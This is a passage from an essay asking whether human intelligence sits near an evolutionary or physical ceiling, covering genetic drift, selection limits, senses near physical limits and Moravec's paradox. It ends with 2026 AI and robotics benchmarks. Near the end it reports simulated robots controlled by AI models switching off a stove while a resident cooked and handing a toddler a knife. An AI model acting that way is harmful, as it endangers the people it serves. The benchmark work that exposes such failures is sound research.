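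Hu and colleagues reported a much smaller number in *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck* (2023). Using the genomes of 3,154 living people, they estimated that our ancestors numbered only about 1,280 breeding individuals between 930,000 and 813,000 years ago.

The severe bottleneck that Hu and colleagues reported is probably not real. It showed up in African populations but not in others, even though the two groups separated less than 100,000 years ago and should share any earlier bottleneck. Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024), in *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, simulated a population that had declined only mildly. Two other methods recovered its history roughly correctly, but Hu and colleagues' method inferred a severe crash that was not in the simulation. Cousins and Durvasula (2025), in *Insufficient Evidence for a Severe Bottleneck in Humans*, found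 that a model without the bottleneck fits the real data better. The Natural History Museum's *Human ancestors may have almost died out after ancient population crash* adds that fossils from the period come from many parts of the world.

A single population size may also be too simple. *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure* presents a model that fits the data better by assuming that our ancestors split into two populations that later mixed, and that one of them went through a sharp bottleneck after the split.

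Even if the severe bottleneck was real, it doesn't explain why brains stopped growing. A population of 1,280 would lose about 85 percent of its genetic variation over 117,000 years, which would slow adaptation. But in Gingerich's fossil series, brains started growing again about 700,000 years ago, after the supposed bottleneck, and stopped much later. I therefore use a population of 10,000 for the period when brains stopped growing, though this could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

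### The drift barrier

The geneticist Michael Lynch proposed that selection refines a trait only until the next improvement is too small to overcome drift. According to this drift-barrier hypothesis, traits stop short of the best possible level, and the gap is larger in smaller populations.

The best evidence comes from mutation rates. Most mutations that affect fitness are harmful, so selection should generally favor more accurate copying of DNA. *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features* reports that mutation rates fall roughly in proportion as *Ne* rises over a thousandfold range across species. It also reports that enzymes outside a cell's central metabolism are on average about 30 times less efficient than those within it, perhaps because improving them adds less to fitness. Some single-celled organisms have an *Ne* above 100 million, according to *Evolutionary scaling of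 maximum growth rate with organism size*. Selection in these organisms can therefore act on fitness differences ten thousand times smaller than the smallest it can act on in humans.

To apply this to intelligence, suppose *Ne* is 10,000 and each standard deviation of intelligence raises fitness by 5 percent. Nobody has measured this effect in ancestral foragers, and ancient DNA from West Eurasia suggests it was closer to 1 percent, if selection there acted on intelligence at all. The barrier is at an *s* of about 1/20,000, or 0.00005. The last two columns compare a variant's chance of spreading to everyone with that of a variant that has no effect.

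| Effect of one copy on intelligence | *s* | If it raises intelligence | If it lowers intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 standard deviations (0.3 IQ points) | 0.001 | 40 times | almost zero |
| 0.001 standard deviations (0.015 IQ points) | 0.00005 | 2.3 times | 0.31 times |
| 0.0001 standard deviations (0.0015 IQ points) | 0.000005 | 1.1 times | 0.90 times |

Selection separates helpful variants from harmful ones easily in the first row, unreliably in the second and barely in the third.

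In this example, most of the variants behind ordinary differences in intelligence probably have effects above the barrier. If 10,000 equally important variants, each at 50 percent frequency, explained half of the variation, each copy would change intelligence by 0.01 standard deviations, ten times the barrier. With a million such variants, the effect of each copy would equal the barrier. But if fitness rose by only 1 percent per standard deviation, the barrier would rise to 0.005 standard deviations, and many more variants would fall near or below it.

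Tiny flaws could still add up. If mutation is equally likely in both directions, Kimura's formula implies that a site exactly at the barrier has the better version about 88 percent of the time in the long run. With 10,000 such sites, about 1,200 would have the worse version. Correcting both copies of each would add 2.4 standard deviations, or 36 IQ points, if their effects added together. Nobody knows how many such sites exist. Reaching that balance would also take tens of millions of generations, so the sites' present state would mostly reflect ancestors much older than humans. But Algernon's law doesn't rule out this kind of improvement, because no single change is major.

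Drift matters less if an intermediate level of intelligence was best. Lynch and Menor (2025), in *The divergence of mean phenotypes under persistent Gaussian selection*, modelled a trait with a bell-shaped fitness function. When mutation has no preferred direction and many sites affect the trait, the population's average typically differs from the optimum by about

1 / √(2πNs)

where *s* is now the loss of fitness one unit from the optimum. If people one standard deviation from the best level have 2 percent fewer children, this comes to 0.03 standard deviations, or less than half an IQ point. The model assumes asexual reproduction, so the figure is only a rough guide for humans.

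Mutations that affect the brain probably do more harm than good, though. In the model, the average then settles between the optimum and the level that mutation alone would produce. Suppose mutation alone would eventually lower intelligence to 30 standard deviations below the optimum, and selection offsets 99 percent of that decline. The average person would still be 0.3 standard deviations, or 4.5 IQ points, below the optimum.

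### Why a trait can move when its variants barely do

The drift barrier applies to individual variants, but selection acts on people, who carry thousands of them. A trait can therefore change quickly even if drift influences the frequency of each variant that affects it more than selection does.

With a fitness gain of 5 percent per standard deviation, parents average 0.05 standard deviations above their generation. If heritability is 0.5, the breeder's equation gives

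R = 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 standard deviations per generation

After 100 generations, or 2,500 years, average intelligence has risen by 2.5 standard deviations, or nearly 38 IQ points. If the trait depends on the 10,000 variants described above, selection has raised the frequency of each helpful variant from 50 percent to only 51.25 percent. Drift has typically moved each frequency up or down by 3.5 percentage points, almost three times as much. But drift makes some helpful variants more common and others less common, so its combined effect on average intelligence is only about one IQ point.

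With a million variants at the barrier, the average still rises by 2.5 standard deviations. Each variant moves only from 50 percent to about 50.13 percent, but there are a hundred times as many of them.

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, simulated this process in a population of 40 with 1,000 genes, each with a better and a worse version. Selection on each gene was weak enough for drift to dominate. The population started with the better version at about 500 genes. The information they report implies that it ended with about 670, far outside the range that chance alone would produce.

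Drift eventually uses up the variation that selection needs. Alan Robertson showed in 1960 that when selection on each variant is weak, the total gain from the variation already present is about 2N times the gain in the first generation, where N is the population size. A breeder with ten animals can expect about 20 times the first generation's improvement. For a population of 10,000 people, the multiple is about 20,000, so something else would stop the rise in intelligence long before drift did.

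### How weak selection on brain size was

The average selection that produced the human brain was very weak. Bostrom and colleagues cite an estimate that the selection differential for brain weight during the Pleistocene (about 2.6 million to 11,700 years ago) was only 0.0004 per generation. They don't give a unit, but standard deviations would make sense. Using today's standard deviation of 145 ml, parents' brains would have been on average 0.06 ml larger than their generation's average, or about a drop of water.

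The fossils support a figure of that order. Average brain size rose by about 890 ml between *Homo habilis* and late Ice Age *Homo sapiens*, which is about six standard deviations in about 70,000 generations. With a heritability of 0.5, this requires a selection differential of about 0.0002 standard deviations per generation. Drift alone would typically have moved the average by about 270 ml in either direction over that time, so selection was probably involved, but it didn't have to be strong.

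Selection this weak would leave almost every variant that affects brain size below the drift barrier. At a differential of 0.0004, one copy of a variant would need to add about 18 ml to reach that barrier. Brains could still have tripled in size, because small changes in the frequency of many variants add up.

Hawks, in *Our new paper on why human evolution accelerated*, calls the brain's gradual growth a problem, because directional selection would have to stay very weak for a very long time. Selection may instead have been stronger but often reversed. Gingerich estimates that brain size typically changed by 0.15 standard deviations from one generation to the next, more than a thousand times the long-run average, which would mean that most of the changes canceled out.

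Brain size still has plenty of heritable variation. *The evolution of human intelligence and the coefficient of additive genetic variance* estimates from 19 brain-scan studies that the heritable part of brain size has a standard deviation of 7.8 percent of the mean, or about 100 ml. That corresponds to a heritability of about 0.5.

With that much variation, even a slight advantage for larger brains would have visibly increased brain size over 300,000 years. For average brain size to rise by less than one standard deviation in those 12,000 generations, people with brains 145 ml above average must have had, on average, less than 0.02 percent more children. The advantages and disadvantages of a larger brain must therefore have almost exactly balanced over that period, whether in every generation or only on average. Drift cannot explain this balance, because it would not have stopped a steady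 advantage of even 1 percent.

### Whether evolution has a speed limit

Selection on other traits might also have kept intelligence from improving. In 1957 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane calculated the number of deaths needed to replace one version of a gene with another. Strong selection causes more deaths per generation but finishes sooner, so the total hardly depends on its strength. Haldane put it at about 30 times the number of organisms in a generation. If these deaths can remove a tenth of each generation, one replacement takes about 300 generations. At that rate, the human lineage has had time for fewer than a thousand replacements in seven million years, and only 40 during the plateau in brain size.

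But this calculation counts the deaths for each gene separately. A person who dies may carry the worse version of hundreds of genes, so a single death helps to remove all of them. A polygenic trait can also change a lot without any variant replacing another, as in the example where each variant's frequency changed by 1.25 percentage points.

Robert Worden proposed a different limit in 1995, measured in bits. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities, such as two versions of a gene. Worden calculated that selection can usually add only a small fraction of a bit per generation to the genetic information expressed in a trait. Yudkowsky used a looser limit in *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. If a couple has 16 children and only two survive to reproduce, selection has cut the possibilities by a factor of eight, which is three bits.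 For mammals, Yudkowsky estimated about one bit per generation, divided among all the variants under selection.

In 1999, David MacKay calculated that sexual reproduction lets a population gain much more, on the order of √G bits per generation, where *G* is the size of the genome in bits. Worden objected that this assumes each gene adds independently to fitness, which is unrealistic for a whole organism. The assumption is more reasonable for moderate changes in a polygenic trait like test performance.

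Hledík and colleagues explain why the older limits were too strict. Under strong selection, much of the difference in survival speeds up a variant's spread without making it much more likely to spread in the end. Weak selection wastes less in this way, and its effects add up across many genes. They proved that the information gained per generation cannot exceed a limit proportional to population size times the variation in fitness. For 10,000 people, a 5 percent fitness gain per standard deviation and a heritability of 0.5, their formula gives a limit of about 18 bits per generation. Actual gains could be much smaller, but this general limit would not have prevented intelligence from rising.

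### How long a useful variant takes to spread

Lags are a more serious obstacle for individual variants. The earlier estimate was that a variant with a 0.1 percent advantage would take 230,000 years, or 9,200 generations, to reach half the population. Bostrom and colleagues give this figure for a recessive variant, which helps only people with two copies, but such a variant would take far longer.

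It fits a variant whose copies each add 0.1 percent to fitness. If *p* is the variant's frequency, it then changes by sp(1 − p) per generation, an equation that Kimura and Crow, in *Natural selection and gene substitution*, examine in detail. The time from 0.01 to 50 percent is

ln(9,999) / 0.001 ≈ 9,210 generations

For a recessive variant, the change is sp²(1 − p), which is tiny while *p* is small. At a frequency of 0.01 percent, one person in 100 million has two copies. The same increase takes about 10 million generations, or 250 million years. In a population of 10,000, that starting frequency means two copies, so drift would almost certainly eliminate the variant first. The earlier conclusion that larger brains had enough time to spread during the plateau therefore holds only for variants that help in a single copy.

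A new variant must also arise and survive its first few generations. The table shows roughly how long this takes for one particular change to one letter of DNA. The estimates use 25 years per generation, the same 5 percent fitness gain per standard deviation, and the same mutation rate of about once per letter in 100 million births.

| Effect of one copy on intelligence | Average wait for a copy that survives | Time to spread to half the population |
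|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 1.25 million years | 5,000 years |
| 0.1 standard deviations | 12.5 million years | 50,000 years |
| 0.01 standard deviations | 125 million years | 500,000 years |

These waits weaken the second premise of the argument behind Algernon's law, that mutation would already have produced any simple, major improvement. Even a single-letter change that added 15 IQ points with no drawback might never have become established in our species. But if a hundred different changes could each have this effect, one that went on to become established would arise about every 12,500 years. The premise is therefore much stronger for improvements that many different mutations can produce, such as a larger brain, than for one that depends on a specific change to a specific protein.

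## Senses that work close to physical limits

Despite small populations and harmful intermediate steps, selection has brought a few traits close to a limit that no animal or machine could pass. The clearest examples are in the senses. Light comes in indivisible units called photons, so no eye can respond to less than one. If human intelligence had stopped at a hard ceiling of this kind, it should be possible to calculate the ceiling, and people should perform only a little below it.

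### Seeing a few photons

In 1942 Selig Hecht, Simon Shlaer and Maurice Pirenne measured the faintest flash that people can see. After at least half an hour in the dark, their observers looked slightly to one side of a flash lasting a thousandth of a second, so that its light fell where the retina has many rods, the cells that work in dim light. To see the flash six times in ten, they needed between 54 and 148 photons at the surface of the eye. Hecht's group estimated that the surface reflects 4 percent of the photons, the lens and fluids absorb about half of the rest, and the rods absorb only a fifth of those that reach the retina, so the rods absorbed roughly 5 to 14 photons.

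They checked this with a method that didn't require knowing the losses. The number of photons in a faint flash varies by chance, so people see some flashes of a given brightness and miss others. If one photon were enough, the brightness would have to rise sevenfold for an observer to go from seeing 20 percent of flashes to seeing 80 percent. If six were needed, it would only have to double. The three researchers tested themselves with dozens of flashes at each of several brightnesses, and their results fitted a threshold of five to seven photons.

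Those photons were spread over about 500 rods. If six photons landed at random, two of them would hit the same rod only about 3 percent of the time, so one photon must be enough to trigger a rod.

*Direct detection of a single photon by humans* (Tinsley, Molodtsov and colleagues, 2016) tested whether a person can notice a single photon. The researchers fired laser pulses into a crystal, which occasionally produced a pair of photons. One photon went to a camera, used to confirm that a pair had formed, and the other went toward the eye of one of three trained men. Each trial had two marked moments 0.8 seconds apart, and the man had to say which one had contained the photon. The camera confirmed a pair in 2,420 of the 30,767 trials. The men were right in 51.6 percent of these, compared with 50 percent for guessing (P = 0.0545). In the 242 of these where they felt most confident, they were right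 60 percent of the time (P = 0.001).

Even a perfect observer would have done little better. Only about 20 percent of the photons reached the eye, and about 30 percent of those produced a signal in the retina, so a photon registered in roughly 6 percent of trials. Someone who noticed every signal and guessed on the other trials would have scored 53 percent.

The evidence that people can notice one photon is still thin, because it depends heavily on the answers participants felt confident about, and none of the three men had a significant result on his own. *Primate retina trades single-photon detection for high-fidelity contrast encoding* argues that the retina gives up some of this sensitivity to represent contrast more accurately. Manasseh, de Balthasar and colleagues (2013), in *Retinal and post-retinal contributions to the quantum efficiency of the human eye*, suggest that the brain's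 limited capacity to process signals, rather than the rods, sets the threshold for conscious seeing.

The rods themselves could be improved only a little. The camera in Tinsley's experiment detected about 95 percent of the photons that reached it, while the eye registers 10 percent by Hecht's figures or 30 percent by Tinsley's. An engineer could therefore make the eye at most three to ten times better at detecting photons.

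### Sounds fainter than the ear's own noise

The faintest audible tone moves the eardrum by about a trillionth of a meter, a hundredth of the width of a hydrogen atom, according to *How Exceptional Is the Ear?* (Bergevin, Freeman and Coffin, 2025). Inside the ear, the tone moves the membrane that supports the hair cells by about 100 trillionths of a meter. Each hair cell has a bundle of tiny projections that produces a signal when it bends.

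Heat also makes the bundle move. Physics gives the typical size of this movement as

√(k_BT / κ)

where k_BT is the thermal energy and κ is the bundle's stiffness. With a stiffness of about 0.001 newtons per meter, the result is 2 nanometers. Experiments on frog and turtle hair cells have found 3 to 4 nanometers. The bundle's random movement therefore seems to be at least 20 times as large as the movement that the faintest sound causes.

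The ear can still detect the sound by averaging readings from many cells over a fraction of a second. Averaging *n* independent readings reduces random error by a factor of √n, so 400 readings would reduce an error of 2 nanometers to 0.1 nanometers.

Bergevin and colleagues call it "unclear" whether the ear detects signals below its thermal noise. Nobody has measured how much heat moves the hair bundles in a living mammal's ear, and hair cells also use energy to amplify sound. They recount that the physicist William Bialek once argued, wrongly, that quantum uncertainty limits hearing. Hearing is probably close to a physical limit, but the exact limit is harder to identify than it is for vision.

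### A bacterium that falls short

Howard Berg and Edward Purcell calculated a limit for chemical sensing in 1977. A cell can measure the concentration of a chemical only by counting molecules as they drift into it, which Aquino, Wingreen and Endres (2015), in *Know the Single-Receptor Sensing Limit?*, compare to counting photons in near darkness. Because the molecules arrive at random, the smallest possible relative error is about

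1 / √(DrcT)

where *D* is how fast the molecules spread, *r* is the cell's radius, *c* is the concentration and *T* is the time spent counting. *Functional and evolutionary aspects of chemoreceptors* considers a cell one micrometer in radius that measures a typical small molecule at a concentration of one micromole per liter. To get within 1 percent, the cell has to count about 10,000 molecules, which by this formula takes 17 milliseconds. A single receptor with a radius of one nanometer would need 17 seconds.

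Berg and Purcell argued that the bacterium *E. coli* comes close to this limit when it swims toward food, and biologists believed this for nearly 50 years. *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues, 2025) measured the signaling inside individual cells and found that it carries about a hundredth of the useful information carried by the arriving molecules. In steeper gradients, the cells get up to a tenth of the information that physics allows.

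A bacterium can misjudge many of its short runs and still drift toward food on average, although Berg and Purcell had assumed it must judge each one correctly. Mattingly and colleagues calculated that an ideal cell with the same swimming speed would climb a gradient much faster, so better sensing would be useful. They don't know why better sensing hasn't evolved. A more accurate sensor might use too much energy, or the cell's need to detect many chemicals over a wide range of concentrations might limit its accuracy.

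### The best possible insect eye

An insect's compound eye has many small lenses that point in slightly different directions. Light passing through a lens of width *d* spreads by an angle of about λ/d, where λ is its wavelength, so smaller lenses give a blurrier image. But larger lenses have to point in directions that are further apart. On an eye of radius *R*, neighboring lenses differ by an angle of d/R. The sum of the two angles is smallest when they are equal:

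d = √(λR)

In his physics lectures, Richard Feynman calculated the lens width that would give a bee's compound eye the sharpest vision. For an eye with a radius of 3 millimeters and light with a wavelength of 0.4 micrometers, he got 35 micrometers. A real bee's lenses are about 30 micrometers wide.

The bee's eye is close to a limit on compound eyes, but other kinds of eye can resolve much finer detail. With the best lens width, a bee's eye resolves about two-thirds of a degree, while a human eye, with its single large lens, resolves about a sixtieth of a degree. By the same formula, a compound eye would have to be more than nine meters across to match the human eye. The bee's eye is therefore near a local optimum. Similarly, even if human brains were almost as good as brains of their kind can be, a different design might still be far better.

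### Why reasoning had less chance of reaching a limit

Selection had unusually favorable conditions for improving the rod. A perfect detector would respond to every photon, so improvement meant raising one quantity, the share of photons detected, toward a limit set by physics. Catching more light helped animals that were active in the dark, generation after generation. Lampreys, whose ancestors split from ours about 500 million years ago, also have cells that respond to single photons, so this ability is probably at least that old. For much of that time, our ancestors were fish and other small animals, and their populations were probably far larger than those of early humans, so selection could act on smaller advantages.

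Human reasoning evolved under worse conditions than these senses did. The human brain grew in far less time and in a much smaller population. Reasoning also draws on several abilities that may compete with one another, and its benefits probably depended on food, culture and the intelligence of other people. Nobody has calculated how well the best possible reasoner would do, except on narrow problems.

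*E. coli*'s chemical sensing is still far from the physical limit, even though its populations have been enormous and bacteria have probably followed chemical trails for billions of years. Human reasoning has had much less time and weaker selection, so it would be surprising if it had reached such a limit. Reasoning could still have stopped at a level where further improvement would have lowered fitness overall, and the same may be true of *E. coli*'s sensing.

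The senses also have obvious flaws. Human eyes have a blind spot, can't see the ultraviolet patterns that bees see on flowers, and work less well at night than a cat's. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) points out that we see fine detail and color well only near the center of our gaze. An eye can have near-perfect rods and still have these flaws, and a brain that performs one operation almost perfectly may likewise be poor at others.

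### Combining what the senses report

The brain does seem to perform one operation almost perfectly. In 2002 Marc Ernst and Martin Banks asked people to judge an object's size by sight and touch together, and added varying amounts of visual noise. If the errors of the two senses are independent and tend in neither direction, the best estimate is a weighted average. The weight for vision is

w_V = (1/σ_V²) / (1/σ_V² + 1/σ_H²)

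where σ_V and σ_H are the typical errors of vision and touch. If vision is typically off by 3 millimeters and touch by 4, vision should get 64 percent of the weight, and the combined error falls to 2.4 millimeters. Ernst and Banks found that people's judgments came close to this rule. As vision got noisier, people relied more on touch.

People adjust these weights even for tools their ancestors never used. *Visual-haptic integration with pliers and tongs* reports that they allow for how a tool changes the sensitivity of touch. Allen and Goldreich (2026), in *Humans optimally integrate cutaneous and proprioceptive cues in haptic size perception*, found that people also combine cues near-optimally within touch itself, when judging the size of a disk from the spacing of their fingers and the curve pressing into their skin. However, Kirsch and Kunde (2019), in *Multisensory integration in virtual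 interactions with distant objects*, had people enclose objects on a screen with cursors they moved by hand, and the results followed the general pattern but differed systematically from the predicted values.

Deliberate reasoning about evidence is often much worse. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people how likely it was that a taxi in an accident was blue. In the problem, 85 percent of the city's taxis are green and 15 percent are blue, and a witness who identifies colors correctly 80 percent of the time says the taxi was blue. The most common answer was 80 percent. But out of 100 taxis, the witness would correctly call 12 blue and wrongly call 17 blue, so the probability is 12/29, or about 41 percent.

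People do better when the problem is easier to picture. Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage reported in 1995 that stating similar problems as counts of cases instead of percentages raised the share of correct answers from 16 to 46 percent. Most answers were still wrong, even though the calculation takes only a few lines. The skill of combining sight and touch doesn't carry over to reasoning in general. Even if it did, weighing two given pieces of evidence is a small part of solving a hard problem, which also requires thinking of possible explanations and working out what follows from them.

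### Ten bits a second

The best-known candidate for a numerical limit on human thought comes from Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister. They estimate that people perceive, decide and act at about 10 bits per second. A fast typist, for example, produces two words a second, or ten characters. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister collected similar figures for other activities:

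| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorizing binary digits (world record) | 4.9 |
| Playing Tetris at a high rank | 7 |
| Typing 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded (record) | 11.8 |
| Memorizing the order of a deck of cards (record) | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognizing objects | 30–50 |

The senses take in far more. Each eye has six million color-detecting cells, each of which can transmit about 270 bits per second, for a total of about 1.6 billion. In the Transmitter interview *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister said he and Zheng had found no good proposal for what causes the limit. He suggested that the brain may need so many neurons to switch quickly between different sets of 10 bits, as a driver does when looking from the mirror to the speedometer.

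The figure depends heavily on what one counts. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the figure includes only differences that change the outcome of a task, so pressing a key harder adds nothing. According to *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025), speech carries about 39 bits per second if one counts its sounds, but only about 13 if one counts words. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei accepted the low figure for conscious tasks, but told The New York Times (2024) that including the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip would give a vastly higher rate. In 2025 Sauerbrei and J. Andrew Pruszynski published *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*.

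The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that conscious thought seems to have a natural speed limit, which neural engineering may not be able to bypass. But the limit does not seem to come from physics. A single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second, as much as Zheng and Meister estimate for the whole person. They think this rate was enough for our ancestors because the world they lived in was slow. They also suggest that we follow one train of thought at a time because we inherited our brains from animals that used theirs to steer toward food, and an animal can move in only one direction at once. Machines do not have this restriction, so organizers of StarCraft tournaments slow them down to a human pace.

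Bits per second are also a poor measure of how good a thought is. A chess player who spends three minutes choosing among 30 possible moves produces about 5 bits, or 0.03 bits per second. A beginner and a grandmaster who take the same time have the same rate, although the grandmaster chooses much better moves. So even a strict limit of 10 bits per second would not be a ceiling on intelligence.

### What a limit on thinking would look like

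Human vision comes close to the calculated limit on detecting photons. A similar bound for reasoning, with human performance just below it, would be the strongest sign of a limit on intelligence, but nobody has produced one.

Small differences between people would be weaker evidence of a physical limit, because a trait can be uniform for other reasons. Nearly everyone has five fingers on each hand, though no law of physics rules out six. Hecht's observers differed less than threefold in the light they needed, but IQ scores can't show whether people differ a little or a lot in absolute terms, because test makers choose the scale. If most people were at a ceiling, however, those who already had many variants associated with higher scores should gain little from more of them. Polygenic scores work reasonably well without allowing for this, which suggests that most people are not at a ceiling,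 though it is weaker evidence about the very top of the range.

Convergence would be better evidence of a limit, because unrelated species that face the same limit should end up at the same level. Flies and horseshoe crabs have light-detecting cells that use different chemistry from our rods but also respond to single photons. Intelligence shows some convergence too, since crows match apes on some tests of reasoning. But that level was not a ceiling, because human ancestors went well past it. No other lineage has reached the human level, so we can't tell whether others would have stopped there.

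## Moravec's paradox and the evolutionary age of human abilities

The senses had hundreds of millions of years to approach their limits, while abstract thought had far less time. In *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1988) used this difference to explain why computers could match adults fairly easily on intelligence tests or at checkers, but it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in seeing and moving. This pattern is now called Moravec's paradox.

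Moravec thought that seeing and moving only look easy because evolution has made us so good at them. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and humans have not yet mastered it. If that is right, human reasoning stopped well short of what is possible. The inference runs roughly like this:

1. The longer selection has worked on an ability, the closer the ability is to the best possible.
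2. The closer an ability is to the best possible, the harder it is for a machine to match.
3. Machines match human abstract thought easily, but human perception and movement only with difficulty.
4. So human abstract thought is far from the best possible.

"Best possible" here has to mean best performance, because a machine's success at algebra can't show that being better at algebra would have helped foragers raise more children.

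### Whether older abilities are better optimized

Erdil (2024) points out in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that evolution is likely to have refined an ability well only if the ability is old and has mattered a great deal to fitness. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Animals have also signaled to each other for a very long time, but a brilliant communicator gains little if others can't understand it, so Erdil thinks selection did little to improve communication before human culture took off.

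The senses support this only in part. The eye's rods are close to a physical limit, but *E. coli*'s chemical sensing, which is probably much older, is not. Extra time may also stop helping. Akbari and colleagues calculate that a trait that depends on many genetic variants with small effects can reach a new optimum in about 100 generations, so another hundred million years would matter mainly where an improvement needed rare mutations. Erdil accepts that if evolution found the best design quickly, more time would have added nothing.

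It is also hard to say how old reasoning is. Crows and apes solve some of the same problems as humans, and people often reason by picturing things, which uses the older visual system. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan suggested in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology, January 2026) that there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a mind could learn without such older systems.

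Evolution also cannot have encoded skills directly in the brain's connections, because the genome is too small. Erdil estimates that the brain has about 100 trillion connections, which would take 100 terabytes to store at one byte each. The genome has three billion letters, which hold at most 750 megabytes, less than a hundred-thousandth as much. Genes can therefore specify how to build a brain and how it should learn, but not the strength of each connection. A child learns to recognize a cup from a few years of looking at things. Selection may still have made brains especially quick to learn that kind of skill, which is the version of Moravec's idea that Erdil defends.

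Erdil proposes measuring past selection by how little people differ after equal training. The best mathematicians may be ten times as productive as typical ones, whereas nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as another person's. But nearly everyone speaks their native language fluently even though language is recent, so by this measure ordinary conversation would look almost as highly optimized as walking.

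### Whether optimized abilities are hard to copy

A trait can be close to a physical limit and still be easy for engineers to beat. A good camera misses fewer photons than the eye does, because detecting light is a simple task that engineers could design for directly. Recognizing a friend from behind in a crowd is hard to copy because it depends on a great deal of knowledge, whether or not the brain does it in the best way.

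The reverse inference, from "easy to match" to "badly optimized", works well for arithmetic. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, and most people can't do it in their heads. A brain with many billions of neurons has enough hardware for the job, so it must be using that hardware poorly.

Chess is a less clear case. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by a single point in a six-game match in 1997, it examined about 200 million positions a second, while Kasparov could consider only a few. The computer won by being much faster, so its victory is weak evidence about whether Kasparov's way of choosing moves was bad.

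### Reasoning and seeing in late 2026

Moravec had in mind programs such as STRIPS, which planned how to stack blocks from a complete list of rules. Narayanan objects that such programs failed as soon as they left their closed worlds, and that reasoning about open-ended matters such as law or scientific research was still "very much unsolved". For mathematics, at least, that is out of date, since AI has now proved major theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. But this progress took about half a century after STRIPS and required vast amounts of human writing to learn from. Abstract thought was therefore hard for machines to match, even though they mastered parts of it before housework.

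AI models still make mistakes about pictures that a child would not. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try, but averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of the same question. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. More time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols, which suggests that the models were misreading the pictures, not just reasoning badly about them.

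The 73 percent depends partly on how many of the questions involved pictures. It also depends on how Kelly and colleagues chose their starting questions, since they kept only those that at least one model had already failed and that would make a failure look absurd. The figure therefore doesn't measure how hard vision is in general. Still, *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses in models on 2,876 visual questions that people answer easily. In an example from Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), three leading models were shown a library shelf with visible gaps and answered, on all three attempts, that two more books would not fit.

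The gap between people and machines in language and vision is narrowing. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, ran 72,191 tests of whether judges could tell people's answers from a machine's. The vision tasks included naming colors and detecting objects. The tests measure how humanlike an answer is, not whether it is correct.

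### Robots in unfamiliar homes

In September 2026 the robot maker Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 homes that its robots had never entered. The robots had to tidy a living room, make a bed or fold towels. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that they completed 56 percent of trials. According to Tencent Tech's *Figure租了30套房*, tidying meant putting away all 13 to 15 toys, and a trial failed if a person had to step in even once for safety. The robots had practiced the same three chores elsewhere, so the test shows how well they cope with new rooms and objects, not with new chores. They were also slow, taking more than five minutes to fold four towels in one demonstration described in Zhidongxi's *Figure新模型来了* (2026).

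Researchers can test robots on a wider range of chores in simulated kitchens. *CheckVLA* (2026) reported in July that its system succeeded 36.1 percent of the time on a set of 50 household tasks, slightly ahead of the other published systems it considered. Success rates vary widely between tasks. *LY-GWM-RoboCasa-Human300* (2026) describes a system that scored 23.6 percent overall. The system moved an object from the sink to the counter in 97 percent of attempts, turned off the stove in 13 percent, and never succeeded in arranging the tea things.

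Precise placement is particularly hard. In *CAPEX* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to set a mug within 4 centimeters of the right spot under a coffee machine. It succeeded in 3 of 20 attempts, or 6 of 20 with the researchers' method for learning from experience. Each attempt began where a person steering the same simulated robot had already demonstrated the task, so the robot's body was capable of it. The 4-centimeter margin is also generous compared with threading a needle, which people do to within a fraction of a millimeter.

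*World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation* (2026) reports much better results. General-purpose models that had first practiced in simulation succeeded 75 to 100 percent of the time on eight tasks with objects that differed from the ones in the demonstration. A typical attempt took 3.6 to 10.4 minutes, depending on the model, and the robot spent most of that time waiting for the model to respond.

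An AI model's success at a household task in one home is a poor predictor of its success in another. *HomeLoop* (2026) tested Google's Gemma model in simulated homes. Of the 11 tasks it passed in the main house, it failed 9 in at least one other home. In seven of eight homes, it switched off the stove while a resident was cooking. A simple scripted program had completed all of these tasks.

*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) offers the most useful comparison for Moravec's claim because it tested Anthropic's Claude models on the same six everyday scenarios in two ways. When the scenarios were described in text, the models nearly always behaved well. When the models had to control a simulated robot, they often failed to understand their surroundings, and one of the smaller models brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed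 the scenarios to provoke failures, so these are not everyday rates. The results still show that a model can know not to hand a toddler a knife and fail to notice that it is doing so.

### Scarce data

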